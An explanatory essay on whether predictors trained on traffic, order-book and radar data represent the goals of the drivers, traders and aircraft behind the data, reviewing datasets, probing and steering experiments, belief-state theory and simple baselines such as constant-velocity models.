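# Do predictors of traffic, market and battlefield data model the agents behind the data?

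## What traffic, market and battlefield data record about the people behind them

Predictive models of human activity use a record of what people have done to estimate what comes next. Engineers train them on the movements of cars, orders that reach a stock exchange, and radar tracks of aircraft and drones. For example, when a car slows near a junction, a model in another vehicle has to estimate where that car will be in five seconds. It may stop, carry straight on, or turn. The driver probably knows which, but the model has only a map and the car's recent positions and speed.

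A model could correctly predict a braking car's next move in several ways. It might have learned that cars braking this far from a junction usually turn. It might have learned that this driver is cautious and brakes for everything. Or it might estimate where the driver is going and work out the turn from that. The forecast could be the same in each case, which is why researchers disagree about what such models contain. One question is whether a predictor must model people's intentions to predict their behavior well. Another is whether the agents in traffic and market predictors, if there are any, are anything like simulacra. The writer janus used that term for the characters that appear when a trained language model runs, and called the model itself a simulator.

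### What the records contain

Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, describe the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of 574 hours of traffic from six American cities. Ten times a second, it records the position, heading, dimensions and velocity of a box around each road user. It also includes the state of the traffic lights and a map of lane centres, road edges, stop signs, crosswalks and speed bumps. Drivers appear only as moving boxes, and the listed fields include no destination or turn signal. Destination labels are rare in other datasets too. *Behavioral Intention Prediction in Driving Scenes* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tabulates 17 datasets, of which only LOKI lists the destination among its annotations.

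Most modern exchanges keep a limit order book, which lists the orders still waiting for a match. The stream of orders, cancellations and trades that changes the book is called the order flow. In Nasdaq's feed, whose format is public, each order that joins the visible book generates a message with the time in nanoseconds since midnight, a reference number, the side (buy or sell), the number of shares, the stock and the price. One version of this message adds a four-character code for the member firm, while the other doesn't identify anyone. Later executions and cancellations carry the same reference number, so a subscriber can follow a single order, but no account field links it to the same trader's next order. Hidden orders appear in the feed only when they trade, and since July 2014 the feed has marked every such trade "buy", whichever side the hidden order was on.

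Some organisations have more detailed records. In *TradeFM*, Kawawa-Beaudan, Sood and colleagues (2026) trained a model at J.P. Morgan on proprietary records that include sequences grouped by market participant. American regulators have the Consolidated Audit Trail, which attaches an anonymised customer number to every order event and so lets them follow one customer across brokers and exchanges. In its *Joint Industry Plan* order (2026), the US Securities and Exchange Commission removed the requirement to report customers' names and addresses to that system but kept the numbers. An analyst can use these numbers to link two orders to the same customer, but the records do not include the reason for either order.

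Radar records even less. In *Inferring Group Intent as a Cooperative Game* (2025), a target's state is its position and velocity in two dimensions, and the tracker holds several targets as an unordered set, with no labels to tell them apart. *AeroIntent* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2026), which uses data from simulated drone flights, adds a time and a confidence value to each radar state, and its data have gaps where the radar gets no return. Neither includes the order from command. Camera footage records different information. Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*, reported on a Ukrainian platform built around millions of battlefield images, which developers use to train models that recognise and classify tanks, artillery and drones. A correct classification identifies the vehicle but not what its crew intends to do with it.

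Better sensors would not record people's intentions. Peché, Matveev and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic and Robust Task Allocation for Combat Objectives in Adversarial Multi-Agent Environments*, used logs from the video game *World of Tanks: HEAT*, where the developer can record the position and health of all 20 vehicles directly. They still found strategic intent "not directly observable from the available telemetry", so they inferred it in hindsight, counting a player as committed to a base if the vehicle's distance to that base kept shrinking.

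These records are all *agent-generated telemetry*, meaning measurements of what actors do (positions, orders, sensor returns) that no actor composed as a message to a reader. The "messages" in an exchange feed are messages only in the networking sense. By contrast, people write text for readers and put their beliefs and reasons into words, as in "I'm leaving early because the bridge is shut." A language model's training data therefore contains millions of descriptions of intentions. Vehicle tracks contain none, so if a model trained on them represents wants at all, it has had to infer them from movement.

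Records of what people do sometimes also show what they want or intend. A chess record lists moves without the reasons for them, but the rules define each player's goal. A click is a choice among options shown on a screen, so it is closer to a stated preference than a car's position is to a stated destination. A turn signal is a message to other road users, and if a camera records it, a predictor with access to it can partly read the driver's plan instead of inferring it.

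### Training and scoring a predictor

A *predictor* is a model trained to assign probabilities to the next part of a data stream, given the earlier part. Predictors of order flow are trained the same way as language models, as *Do LLMs Understand Limit Order Book Dynamics?* (2026) explains. Engineers split the stream into tokens, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. In *What Do Foundation Models for Market Microstructure Learn?*, Acero (2026) represents each order-book event as four tokens (type, price, size, and time since the previous event) from a vocabulary of 53 symbols.

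The usual score is the *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened, averaged over the stream:

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

Log loss is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms, and lower is better. Suppose that 30 per cent of cars at a certain junction turn left. A model that knows only this figure has a loss of −ln 0.3, or 1.20 nats, each time a car turns left. A model that also uses braking and lane position might give the left turn a probability of 80 per cent, which reduces the loss to 0.22 nats. If that second model gives going straight only 5 per cent and the car goes straight, its loss is 3.00 nats, so confidence helps only when the cues are good. *Prediction pressure* is the push that training exerts on a model to find and keep such cues. In this example, the improvement came from braking and lane position, and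 the model did not have to represent a destination.

No predictor can reduce its loss to zero, because people's choices are partly unpredictable from anything in the record. The lowest loss it can reach is the entropy of the data. Nobody knows that entropy for a real market, so Acero trained models on simulated markets, where it can be calculated.

Motion forecasters usually face a different kind of score. The Argoverse 2 dataset, according to *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), supplies five seconds of movement and asks for the next six. The Waymo task in *MotionLM* (2023) supplies one second and asks for eight. The model offers six possible paths, each with a likelihood. One common measure, minADE, takes whichever of the six lies closest to the real path and averages the distance between the two:

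minADE = min over k of (1/T) Σ ‖true position at t − position at t in path k‖

Under this measure, a model can score well by predicting one path down each exit from the junction, even if it has no information about which exit the driver wants. Ettinger and colleagues also report a measure based on average precision, which accounts for the model's confidence in each path. They biased their selection of test cases towards road users that do something other than drive straight at a steady speed, because most vehicles do just that.

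### Regularities, types and goals

A claim that a predictor "models the driver" can mean at least three things, and they need very different evidence. The predictor might model a *regularity* (a pattern in the data), a *type* (an actor's stable disposition) or a *goal* (an outcome the actor pursues by changing its methods when circumstances change).

| | Regularity | Type | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
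| Traffic | Cars slow before a stop line | A cautious driver who leaves long gaps | Reaching the hospital |
| Markets | A burst of orders makes more orders likely | A momentum trader who buys after rises | Selling 100,000 shares before the close |
| Battlefield | An aircraft of a given speed needs a certain room to turn | A reconnaissance drone | Watching a particular bridge |

People tend to confuse an agent's type with its goal without noticing. The momentum traders in one of Acero's simulated markets have a type but no outcome that they are trying to bring about. Each only follows a fixed rule, trading in the direction that the price has moved over the last 50 messages and sending a market order (one for immediate execution) with probability 0.4 and otherwise a limit order. A predictor could therefore model such a trader perfectly without learning anything about goals.

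Engineering papers also use the word "intention" in confusing ways. An *intention* is ordinarily an actor's current goal together with its commitment to a course of action. Fang and colleagues define it similarly, as a deliberate tendency to take an action or achieve a goal, but they report that most datasets label only manoeuvres, such as whether a pedestrian crosses or a vehicle changes lane. In military work the word can mean even less. The system in *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026) first estimates an aircraft's type, then combines this with the aircraft's behaviour to predict "intent". It labels an attacking multi-role fighter "hostile". That label is useful to a pilot, but it would fit many different missions and doesn't identify the other pilot's goal.

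### Blocking the usual route

Goals and habits lead to different predictions when the usual means stop working. Suppose a delivery driver turns left at a junction every morning to reach a depot, and one day the left turn is closed. A model that has learned the habit will keep predicting a left turn, or will fall back on whatever most cars do at a closed road. If the model instead represents the depot as the driver's goal, it should give more probability to the next street that leads there. The *blocked-route test* checks whether a model predicts that an actor whose usual route is blocked will reach the same end by another.

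The same test works in a market. If a fund has been selling a large holding through small market orders and the buyers at the best price disappear, the test is whether the predictor forecasts that the selling will continue by some other means, such as limit orders at a lower price.

If the training data contain plenty of detours around closed turns, a model can pass the test by learning that pattern without representing any goal, so the blockage has to be of a new kind. The experimenter also needs a second driver whose approach to the junction looks identical but whose earlier route pointed elsewhere. Only a model that tracks where each driver is heading should predict a different detour for each. This requires a long record of each route, and the Waymo task provides only one second of history, which is hardly enough to infer a depot.

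Ordinary logs rarely contain the cases needed. Peché and colleagues note that their logs record the trajectories players took but don't reliably show what would have happened under other assignments. Simulated data are easier to arrange, and AeroIntent comes fairly close to what is needed. Its 22 flight programs carry out five missions (transit, reconnaissance, probe, strike and escape). Chen and colleagues hold back one whole program per mission for testing, so a classifier must recognise reconnaissance, for example, in a flight pattern that was not in its training data. But the benchmark includes no drone that changes course when its way is blocked and still reaches the same end. The classifiers also learn from mission labels taken from the programs themselves, so their success would not show whether training on prediction alone, without labels, produces anything similar.

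### Looking inside a predictor

Researchers can examine a predictor's internal state as well as its behaviour. They test for a *latent agent*, a part of that state that both represents an actor's type or goal and affects the prediction. No single method shows whether both conditions hold.

Researchers can address the first half with a *probe*, a simple model, usually linear, trained to read a chosen quantity from another model's internal activations, the numbers that the network computes on the way to its output. To look for a driver's destination, they would run the forecaster on thousands of trips with known destinations and fit a probe to predict those destinations from the activations. If the probe works on new trips, the activations contain information about the destination. But the input alone may already reveal the destination, so Acero compares probes on the trained model with probes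 on an untrained network of the same design, and with regressions on 22 simple statistics of the same data.

Even with good controls, a successful probe shows that information is present, not that the model uses it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a network that adds three numbers, i, j and k. One hidden unit computes i + j, a second computes i + j + k, and a third holds k. The output copies the second unit and gives the other two a weight of zero. A probe on the first unit reads off i + j perfectly, but the network never uses it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found the same problem in trained language models, where probes could reliably recover linguistic properties that the models could not use for their task. In the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) credit the probing work of 2016 to 2019 with a rich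 catalogue of what is present in activations, but warn that researchers still need to consider carefully what they can conclude from presence alone.

A *removal test* checks whether a model uses a piece of information by deleting it and measuring how much worse the predictions become. The experimenter might delete part of the input, such as the tracks of all neighbouring cars. If the predictions get worse, the model was relying on those cars, though perhaps only as obstacles with a speed. The experimenter can also delete information inside the network. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a study in which researchers removed grammatical information, such as parts of speech, from a model's activations and then measured its performance on its main task. Information that probes could read very accurately did not always matter much to that performance. If the predictions do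 not get worse, the model may still use the deleted information, because the network may keep a second copy of it.

In *steering*, the experimenter adds a multiple of a direction w, often one that a probe has found, to the activations h while the model runs, so that h becomes h + αw. If w stands for "turning left", a positive α should bend the forecast path to the left. *Representation Without Control* (2026) treats this as a stronger causal test than readout alone, since a readable direction may have no effect on the output. Any large enough change to the activations can disturb a network, so *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) also steers in a random direction as a control. If that changes as many answers, the effect is not specific to the chosen direction. Goals are harder to test, because a direction that bends the path to the left may stand for the manoeuvre rather than the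 destination. To tell them apart, the experimenter would have to steer the model while also blocking the road, then check whether the forecast path reaches the same place by another route.

In a *closed-loop rollout*, the predictor runs on its own outputs. TradeFM predicts a trade, a market simulator executes it, and the changed market becomes part of the input for the next prediction. Errors can build up and simulated actors can react to one another, so a rollout exposes failures that one-step scoring misses. Researchers can also run experiments that no exchange would permit, such as inserting an enormous sell order to see how the simulated traders react. Kawawa-Beaudan and colleagues check whether their rollouts reproduce well-known statistical properties of real markets, such as the clustering of volatile periods. Reproducing these properties is weak evidence that a predictor models agents.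 Activity also comes in bursts in one of Acero's simulated markets, which has no traders, only kinds of event that make one another more likely.

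## What optimal prediction requires of a model

Researchers use probes and removal tests to look for a latent agent in a trained model. There is also a mathematical argument that a good enough predictor of people ought to contain one. Most of the argument is ordinary probability theory and hard to dispute, but people disagree about how significant its conclusion is.

The premises are these:

1. An actor has a goal, g, which the record does not show but which affects what the actor does next.
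2. The actor's past behaviour is evidence about g.
3. A predictor gets the lowest average log loss when its probabilities match the true probabilities of what comes next, given the past.
4. Those true probabilities are an average over the possible goals, weighted by how probable each goal is after the behaviour so far.

Written out, the average is:

p(next | past) = Σ p(next | past, g) p(g | past), summed over every possible g

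The term p(next | past, g) gives the probabilities of what an actor with goal g would do next. The term p(g | past) is a *belief state*, the probabilities that an ideal predictor assigns to the hidden causes of the data, here the actor's goals, given the data so far. An ideal predictor therefore forecasts exactly as if it updated a belief state over goals after each observation and averaged its predictions across goals, weighted by each goal's probability.

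The words "as if" matter because different calculations can produce the same forecasts. To conclude that real networks model a latent agent, we also need experiments to show that they come close to the ideal predictor and that they do so by storing something like p(g | past).

### The junction in numbers

Suppose 30 per cent of the cars approaching a junction will turn and the other 70 per cent will go straight. Each second, a car that is going to turn brakes with probability 0.8, and a car that is going straight brakes with probability 0.2. A predictor that ignores the past should always give braking a probability of 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.38.

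Now a car brakes for two seconds running. The two explanations have weights of 0.3 × 0.8² = 0.192 for turning and 0.7 × 0.2² = 0.028 for going straight. The belief that the car will turn is 0.192 / (0.192 + 0.028), or 0.873, and the forecast of braking in the third second is:

0.873 × 0.8 + 0.127 × 0.2 = 0.724

A predictor that sticks to 0.38 loses about 0.24 nats more on that third second, on average. The extra loss is smaller after other histories. It is zero if the car brakes in one second and not in the other, because the belief is then back at 0.3, where it started. Averaged over all two-second histories, the extra loss is 0.08 nats. On a longer approach it grows towards 0.16 nats per second, as the belief settles on the driver's actual plan. However long the approach lasts, a predictor that has to infer the plan loses on average at most 0.61 nats in total (the entropy of a 30/70 choice)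 relative to one that knew the plan from the start.

### A counter makes the same forecasts

There is a simpler way to get the same belief. If p is the probability of turning, b the number of seconds with braking and n the number without, then:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = ln(0.3 / 0.7) + (b − n) × ln 4

The 4 is the ratio of 0.8 to 0.2. Optimal prediction here needs only a counter that goes up by one when the car brakes and down by one when it doesn't, plus a fixed rule for converting the count to a probability. Nothing in this predictor represents a driver, road or destination. A sceptic can say the same of a much larger predictor, arguing that it has learned which cues go with which movements and that beliefs about goals appear only in people's descriptions of it.

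Each reading of the counter corresponds to exactly one probability, so the counter is the belief state in different units. But suppose that the hidden cause is ice. The road is icy on 30 per cent of mornings, and cars brake with probability 0.8 on ice and 0.2 otherwise. The counter, the formula and every forecast stay the same, as they would if 30 per cent of drivers were nervous. So nothing about the counter makes it a record of where someone is going, and neither does the mixture formula, because it holds for any hidden cause.

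Whether the counter is part of a model of intention depends on the rest of the model. A driver who plans to turn brakes, moves across the lane and leaves by a particular exit. A turn signal is evidence of the same plan, but not of ice. If one internal state responded to all these cues and changed all these forecasts, "the car is going to turn" would be a fair description of it. To represent a destination, the state would also have to pass the blocked-route test. Perhaps a large enough collection of counters, wired together in the right way, could do all this, but it would then be doing what people mean by modelling a destination, and the objection would be much weaker.

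Small trained networks sometimes learn something like a counter. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on a *hidden Markov model*, a process that moves at random among hidden states and emits a visible symbol from each. The network relied mostly on the last few symbols. Its output weights nearly matched those of a formula that adds up a fixed contribution from each of the last eight symbols, which is a weighted version of the counter.

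*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) reports that another small transformer matched exact inference about hidden states. On sequences of up to 20 steps, the length used in training, the uncertainty in its forecasts differed from the correct value by an average of 0.000075 bits. This measures only the model's outputs, and the junction example shows that we can't tell from outputs alone which calculation produced them.

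### Causal states and the geometry of beliefs

Computational mechanics, a theory of prediction that grew out of the study of chaotic systems, defines precisely what an optimal predictor must keep track of. The theory puts two possible pasts in the same group whenever they give the same probabilities for the whole future. Each group is called a *causal state*. A predictor that merges two causal states will eventually forecast worse than it could have, but distinguishing between pasts within a causal state does not improve its forecasts.

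At the junction, a car that has braked, coasted and braked again is in the same causal state as a car that has braked once, because both histories give the same belief. The causal states there are the readings of the counter. Causal states group pasts by what follows them, so despite the name they need not match any cause in the world. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) similarly defines a belief state as a summary of the past that predicts the future as well as the whole past does, a definition that a counter can also meet.

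Training usually scores only the next step, but a network should still keep information that matters only later. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, using a process that repeats 0, 1 and a random digit. Someone who joins partway through and sees 0 then 1 knows that the random digit is next and that a 0 will follow it. Someone who sees 1 then 0 also has even odds for the next digit, but the digit after that is a 1 with probability 0.75. A network that merged the two cases would predict the next digit just as well, but would do worse on the one after.

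They trained transformers on hidden Markov models to see whether this information was really there. If η is a row of probabilities, one for each hidden state, then seeing the symbol x changes the belief to:

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

T⁽ˣ⁾ lists the probabilities of moving from one hidden state to another while emitting x, and **1** is a column of ones, so the division makes the new probabilities add up to one. With three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle. In one of the processes, an ideal predictor's beliefs form a fractal. The network received only symbols, yet a linear probe found the same fractal on a plane within its 64-dimensional activations. The pattern collapsed when the researchers shuffled which belief went with which input.

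In a second process, many different beliefs give the same forecast for the next symbol. Distances between the network's internal representations matched distances between beliefs (R² of 0.95) much better than distances between next-symbol forecasts (R² of 0.31). A linear layout of beliefs is not mathematically guaranteed. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves this process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

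They did not check whether their network used the pattern. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested this in *Pretty Linear Liars* on the network trained on the fractal process. An ordinary linear probe recovered the beliefs from the network's activations almost perfectly, but changing the activations along the directions it found barely affected the forecasts. A probe with a penalty on large weights was less accurate (a mean squared error of 0.004, against 0.0001), but shifting the belief along its directions changed the forecasts almost exactly as they should under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence. This showed that the network did use a belief state.

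The network need not follow the update formula step by step. The formula takes symbols one at a time, but a transformer processes them in parallel. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) found that attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to draw on earlier tokens, carries out a partial version of Bayesian updating that works in parallel.

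The evidence gets weaker as the data become more natural. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had one language model write ordinary-looking text while steering its activations in one of eight directions. The direction changed at random under known rules. A second model trained only on the text. A probe on that model identified the current direction 57.7 per cent of the time, compared with 76.2 per cent for an ideal observer that knew the rules and the first model's probabilities.

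In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for such patterns in Gemma-2-9B, an existing language model, without knowing which hidden variables to expect. Five of 13 candidate groups of features passed a test of whether a mixture predicted the next token better than any single feature. Steering supported only one of those five groups, one that seemed to track grammatical person. Levinson calls the findings preliminary.

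The hidden variables in these experiments are states of a random process or properties of text, not agents with goals. The small-scale results are good evidence that training on prediction can produce a belief state about hidden causes. Whether those causes would include a driver's destination depends on the data.

### Why variety favours goals

A model can forecast a driver's turns from stored habits or from a destination, and one method may take much less storage than the other. In a city with 1,000 junctions and 200 common destinations, a model that stores habits needs the usual turn at each junction for each destination, which could mean 200,000 entries. A model that represents goals needs only the 200 destinations, a map and one method for finding routes. At a single junction with two exits, the list of habits has only two entries, so a route-finding method is unnecessary. The goal model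 saves more storage as the number of layouts and destinations grows, and it can also predict turns at a junction that was not in the training data.

Economists and computer scientists describe what an agent wants with a *reward function*, which scores how good each situation or action is, and describe its behavior with a *policy*, which gives its action in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) note in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the reward function is usually much shorter than the policy, especially when the agent has to plan.

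A model also needs fewer numbers if it tracks actors separately. Suppose ten drivers each have three possible destinations. A belief state that covers every combination needs 59,048 independent numbers, while ten separate beliefs need only 20. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, merged the outputs of five hidden processes into one stream of symbols and trained transformers on it. The networks came to use about 10 dimensions, as separate beliefs require, instead of the 242 dimensions of the full joint belief. Even when the processes depended on one another, the networks represented them separately early in training, which made the networks less accurate. A traffic predictor with the same tendency might represent two drivers' plans but miss how the plans depend on each other, for example when each driver is waiting for the other to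 go first.

Variety among people also creates pressure to represent types of people. If every driver in the data follows a fixed rule, the predictor has to infer from each new track which kind of driver produced it. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) derives this for any mixture of fixed sources, including coins with different biases, where forecasts improve as the model sees more tosses. Training on more sources helped in Acero's synthetic markets, where a model trained on one market regime had a loss of 3.57 nats on new regimes, compared with 1.34 for the same amount of data spread over 256 regimes. Inferring the type or source in these examples does not require the model to represent a goal.

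Even when a compact description exists, training may not find it. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tested a transformer that predicted the paths of planets very accurately. Newton's laws describe every orbit in a few lines, but the paper found little sign that the model extrapolated from the masses, relative positions and relative velocities that those laws use. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), which set out to explain the failure, adds that gravitational forces did not emerge even in a network the size of GPT-2 trained on 20 billion tokens. A model can learn the ellipses that planets follow without learning the force that produces them. Similarly, a traffic model may learn the common routes through a city without modeling the drivers who take them.

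### Where the pressure is weak

Goals affect the loss only when they change the forecast. If two destinations require the same driving over the period being scored, p(next | past, g) is the same for both and the belief about g drops out of the formula. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 110 metres in the eight seconds of the Waymo task. If a hospital and a supermarket both lie two kilometres ahead, which one the driver is heading for makes no difference over that distance. The argument about the whole future does not help here, because it assumes that the later steps appear in the same training sequence. When each sequence lasts nine seconds, discarding information that would matter only in the tenth does not increase the loss.

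Aggregation also hides individual goals. Suppose the data record only how many of every 100 cars turn. If each driver independently turns with probability 0.3, the count averages 30, with a standard deviation of 4.6. Learning that one particular driver will turn raises the expected count by 0.7, well within the noise. A market feed that mixes thousands of unnamed traders hides their goals in a similar way, although a large order that one trader splits into many small ones can still produce a detectable pattern.

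A model trained on one town can store that town's habits, for the reasons given above, and has little to gain from representing goals. A model trained on every town may lack the capacity to track a full belief state. Shai and colleagues (2024) point out that for realistic data, such as language or board games, this state would have more dimensions than the network's activations. The network must then compress it and lose some information. Training on log loss favors keeping the information that most improves prediction, so the network is likely to discard a destination that rarely changes the next few seconds.

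### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Suppose that a model does pass the blocked-route test, and forecasts that a certain driver will reach the hospital by whatever road is open. It is natural to conclude that the driver wants to get to the hospital. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour alone does not support this conclusion. They describe an agent as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns rewards into a policy π and includes all the agent's skills and biases:

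p(R) = π

An observer can learn only π, and many combinations of p and R produce it. The driver's policy fits all of these:

- a competent driver who wants to reach the hospital
- a driver who wants to avoid the hospital and always picks the worst way of doing so
- a driver who wants nothing and makes these movements whatever the rewards
- a driver who values each movement for its own sake and never looks further ahead

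More observation doesn't help, because the proof assumes that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, including every possible road closure. The blocked-route test therefore can't distinguish these four drivers.

Scientists often choose the simplest of several competing explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and they find that choosing the simplest doesn't work here. The driver who wants nothing and the one who values each movement are among the simplest explanations, because they need little more than a description of the behaviour. Reversing both the reward and the planner turns the competent driver into the perverse one and adds almost nothing to the program's length. These results require a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could always design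 one that expresses a favourite explanation in a single character.

This is compatible with the claim that goals save space. The shortest program for the driver's behaviour may well contain a map, a method of finding routes and the location of the hospital. A description in which the driver "wants nothing" can also contain all of these, as parts of the planner. The shortest program can therefore include the hospital without establishing whether the driver is seeking it or avoiding it.

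People settle such questions by assuming that others are roughly competent. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative and argue that it can't be inferred from observation. A predictor doesn't need it, because all four drivers produce the same forecasts and the same loss. But a researcher who finds "hospital" in the model's activations needs the assumption to say that this stands for what the driver wants. The assumption is fairly safe for a driver but less safe for a trader who keeps losing money on one position, who may be a bad speculator or may be accepting those losses to protect a larger holding.

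### When an agent description is worth having

Even if many descriptions fit the data, some may be more useful than others. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, proposes that a pattern in data is real if it allows a shorter description than listing every item. He uses pictures made of 900 black and white dots. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, but "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for these dots" is shorter if there are few exceptions. With enough noise, the list of exceptions grows until this description is no shorter than listing every dot.

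For Dennett, beliefs and desires are patterns of this kind in people's behavior. His example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to one simple rule. In principle, someone could build a chess-playing computer out of those cells. An observer could predict its moves perfectly by calculating trillions of cells over many thousands of steps. The observer could also ask what a chess player would do, and get a prediction almost at once that is slightly more likely to be wrong.

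Two people can also use different patterns in the same data. Dennett imagines one gambler who bets on a simple pattern and tolerates many errors, and another who works much harder with a complicated pattern and makes fewer errors. Both get rich, so both patterns are real. On this view, the existence of a counter doesn't refute a description in terms of intentions. The better description gives more accurate forecasts for the effort, and which one is better can differ between a single junction and a whole city.

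Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this idea into a calculation. They compare two ways of predicting a moving object on a small grid with four coloured balloons. A *device* reacts to the square in front of it and its own last move. An *agent* heads for one of the balloons, with some mistakes. If the two start out equally probable, Bayes' rule gives:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

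The table shows the total log loss of each description, in nats, for six paths. The lower score wins.

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Following the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heading for one balloon, then switching to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moving at random | 141.6 | 144.1 |

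For the object that goes straight to a balloon, the difference of 6.85 nats means odds of more than 900 to 1 in favour of an agent. The inefficient path is still classified as an agent's because the balloon is hard to reach by simple reactions. The path that changes direction is classified as an agent's only because Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals. If agents can't switch goals, the agent score is 92.1 and the path is classified as a device's. An analyst who assumed that every driver has one fixed destination could similarly mistake someone who remembers an errand halfway home for a device.

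For some systems, the device description and the agent description are about equally short. A thermostat can be described as a device that turns on the heating below a set temperature or as an agent that tries to keep the room warm. Much the same is true of the braking car at a single junction. Results also depend on which devices and goals the observer considers. The devices on the grid were very limited, and a richer set would have explained more of the paths. An observer with unlimited computation could describe any agent as a device by adding a program that works out what the agent would do, which would lengthen the description by a fixed amount. The distinction therefore matters most to an observer with limited time and memory, such as a trained network.

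Both tests apply to the driver, so they leave open whether anything inside the predictor corresponds to the driver's goal. Dennett's dispute with the philosopher Jerry Fodor concerns a similar question about brains. Fodor held that if beliefs are real, something in the brain must have the same structure as the pattern seen in behaviour. Dennett replied that the pattern could be the combined effect of many small processes, none of which resembles it. The search for latent agents is closer to Fodor's view. If a predictor is more like the brain Dennett describes, its forecasts could reflect where drivers are going, and a probe might still find no single part that represents a destination.

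## How far prediction goes without modelling other agents

If a formula that contains no agents forecasts people as accurately as a large network does, the network's accuracy is no evidence that it represents agents internally. Researchers have found such formulas that work well for pedestrians, drivers' bodies and stock markets. Others have deleted neighbouring road users from the networks' input and found that the forecasts sometimes hardly change.

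### Pedestrians who keep walking

A *constant-velocity model* predicts that a pedestrian will keep repeating their last step. *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues, 2019) compared it with neural networks on ETH and UCY, two public datasets with 1,950 pedestrians in five places. Each model received 3.2 seconds of walking and predicted the next 4.8 seconds. To test a network on one place, the researchers trained it on the other four.

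The constant-velocity model had an average error of 0.39 metres, compared with 0.44 and 0.45 for the two best networks that made a single forecast and 0.99 for a standard recurrent network. In a second test, each model offered 20 paths and only the closest counted. With random changes of direction added, the constant-velocity model had an average error of 0.28 metres, compared with 0.32 for Social GAN, a network that generates sample paths. Social GAN was still more accurate in three of the five places. All these networks date from 2019 or earlier, so this comparison doesn't cover current ones. Engineers still use the constant-velocity model, for example in the robot planner in *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026), which applies it to people who walk in straight lines.

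Some of the networks' errors came from learning the usual walking directions at the training sites, which did not hold at the test site. At four of the five sites, most people walked across the picture, but at the fifth, a hotel, most walked up and down it. A small network trained on the other four sites was wrong by 1.59 metres at the hotel. When the researchers rotated the training paths at random, so that no direction was more common than another, the error fell to 0.30 metres.

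Schöller and colleagues trained two networks to predict pedestrians' paths from only the last step of each path. The networks did as well as with the full history (errors of 0.41 metres against 0.42 for one, and 0.40 against 0.41 for the other). If they had been using the earlier part of the path to work out where someone was heading, the shorter history should have made them worse. The researchers also gave the networks the true future positions of the 12 nearest neighbours, which no real forecaster could have. Both errors rose slightly, to 0.44 metres, and in one case a network forecast a path straight into people who were standing still. These networks therefore reached their accuracy without using neighbours' plans, but the data covered fewer than 2,000 pedestrians. That may be too few for a network to learn how people avoid one another, so neighbours' plans could still be useful to a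 better-trained model.

### Drivers who barely move

An even simpler baseline assumes that nothing moves. *DriveMotion* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) sets a benchmark for forecasting how drivers' bodies move inside the car. The benchmark has 393 hours of recordings from 360 drivers, tracking up to 133 points on the face, body and hands at ten frames a second. A model receives eight seconds of movement and predicts the next four. The table gives the average error, in hundredths of a shoulder width, for all the test windows and for those in which the driver moved least and most.

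| Predictor | All windows | Quietest half | Most active quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last pose | 10.2 | 4.89 | 19.91 |
| Transformer | 9.0 | 4.79 | 17.45 |
| CVAE (a generative network) | 9.4 | 5.06 | 17.86 |
| siMLPe (a small feed-forward network) | 9.5 | 5.14 | 17.62 |
| GRU (a recurrent network) | 9.5 | 5.13 | 18.01 |

Five other learned predictors had larger errors than the frozen pose over all windows. The errors were 10.3 for a model that predicts in a learned internal space (JEPA), 10.4 for an adaptation of Driver-WM (a "world model" of drivers), 11.3 for a diffusion model, 12.7 for a model that turns movement into tokens, and 13.0 for a version built on the language model Llama. The constant-velocity rule, which works well for pedestrians, had an error of 72.2 here because it extended small errors in the measured positions over four seconds as if they were movement.

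The scoring explains part of this. Wang and colleagues scored the two token models on a single sampled future, and one sample usually lies further from the truth than an average of many. On a different measure, of how well a model predicts whether the head, torso and arms will stay still, move a little or move a lot, a token model scored 0.458 near manoeuvres, against 0.215 for the frozen pose (higher is better). But another rule that doesn't model the driver did better than any of the forecasts. It assumes that each part of the body will keep moving as much as it just has, and it scored between 0.59 and 0.65 on the ordinary test windows.

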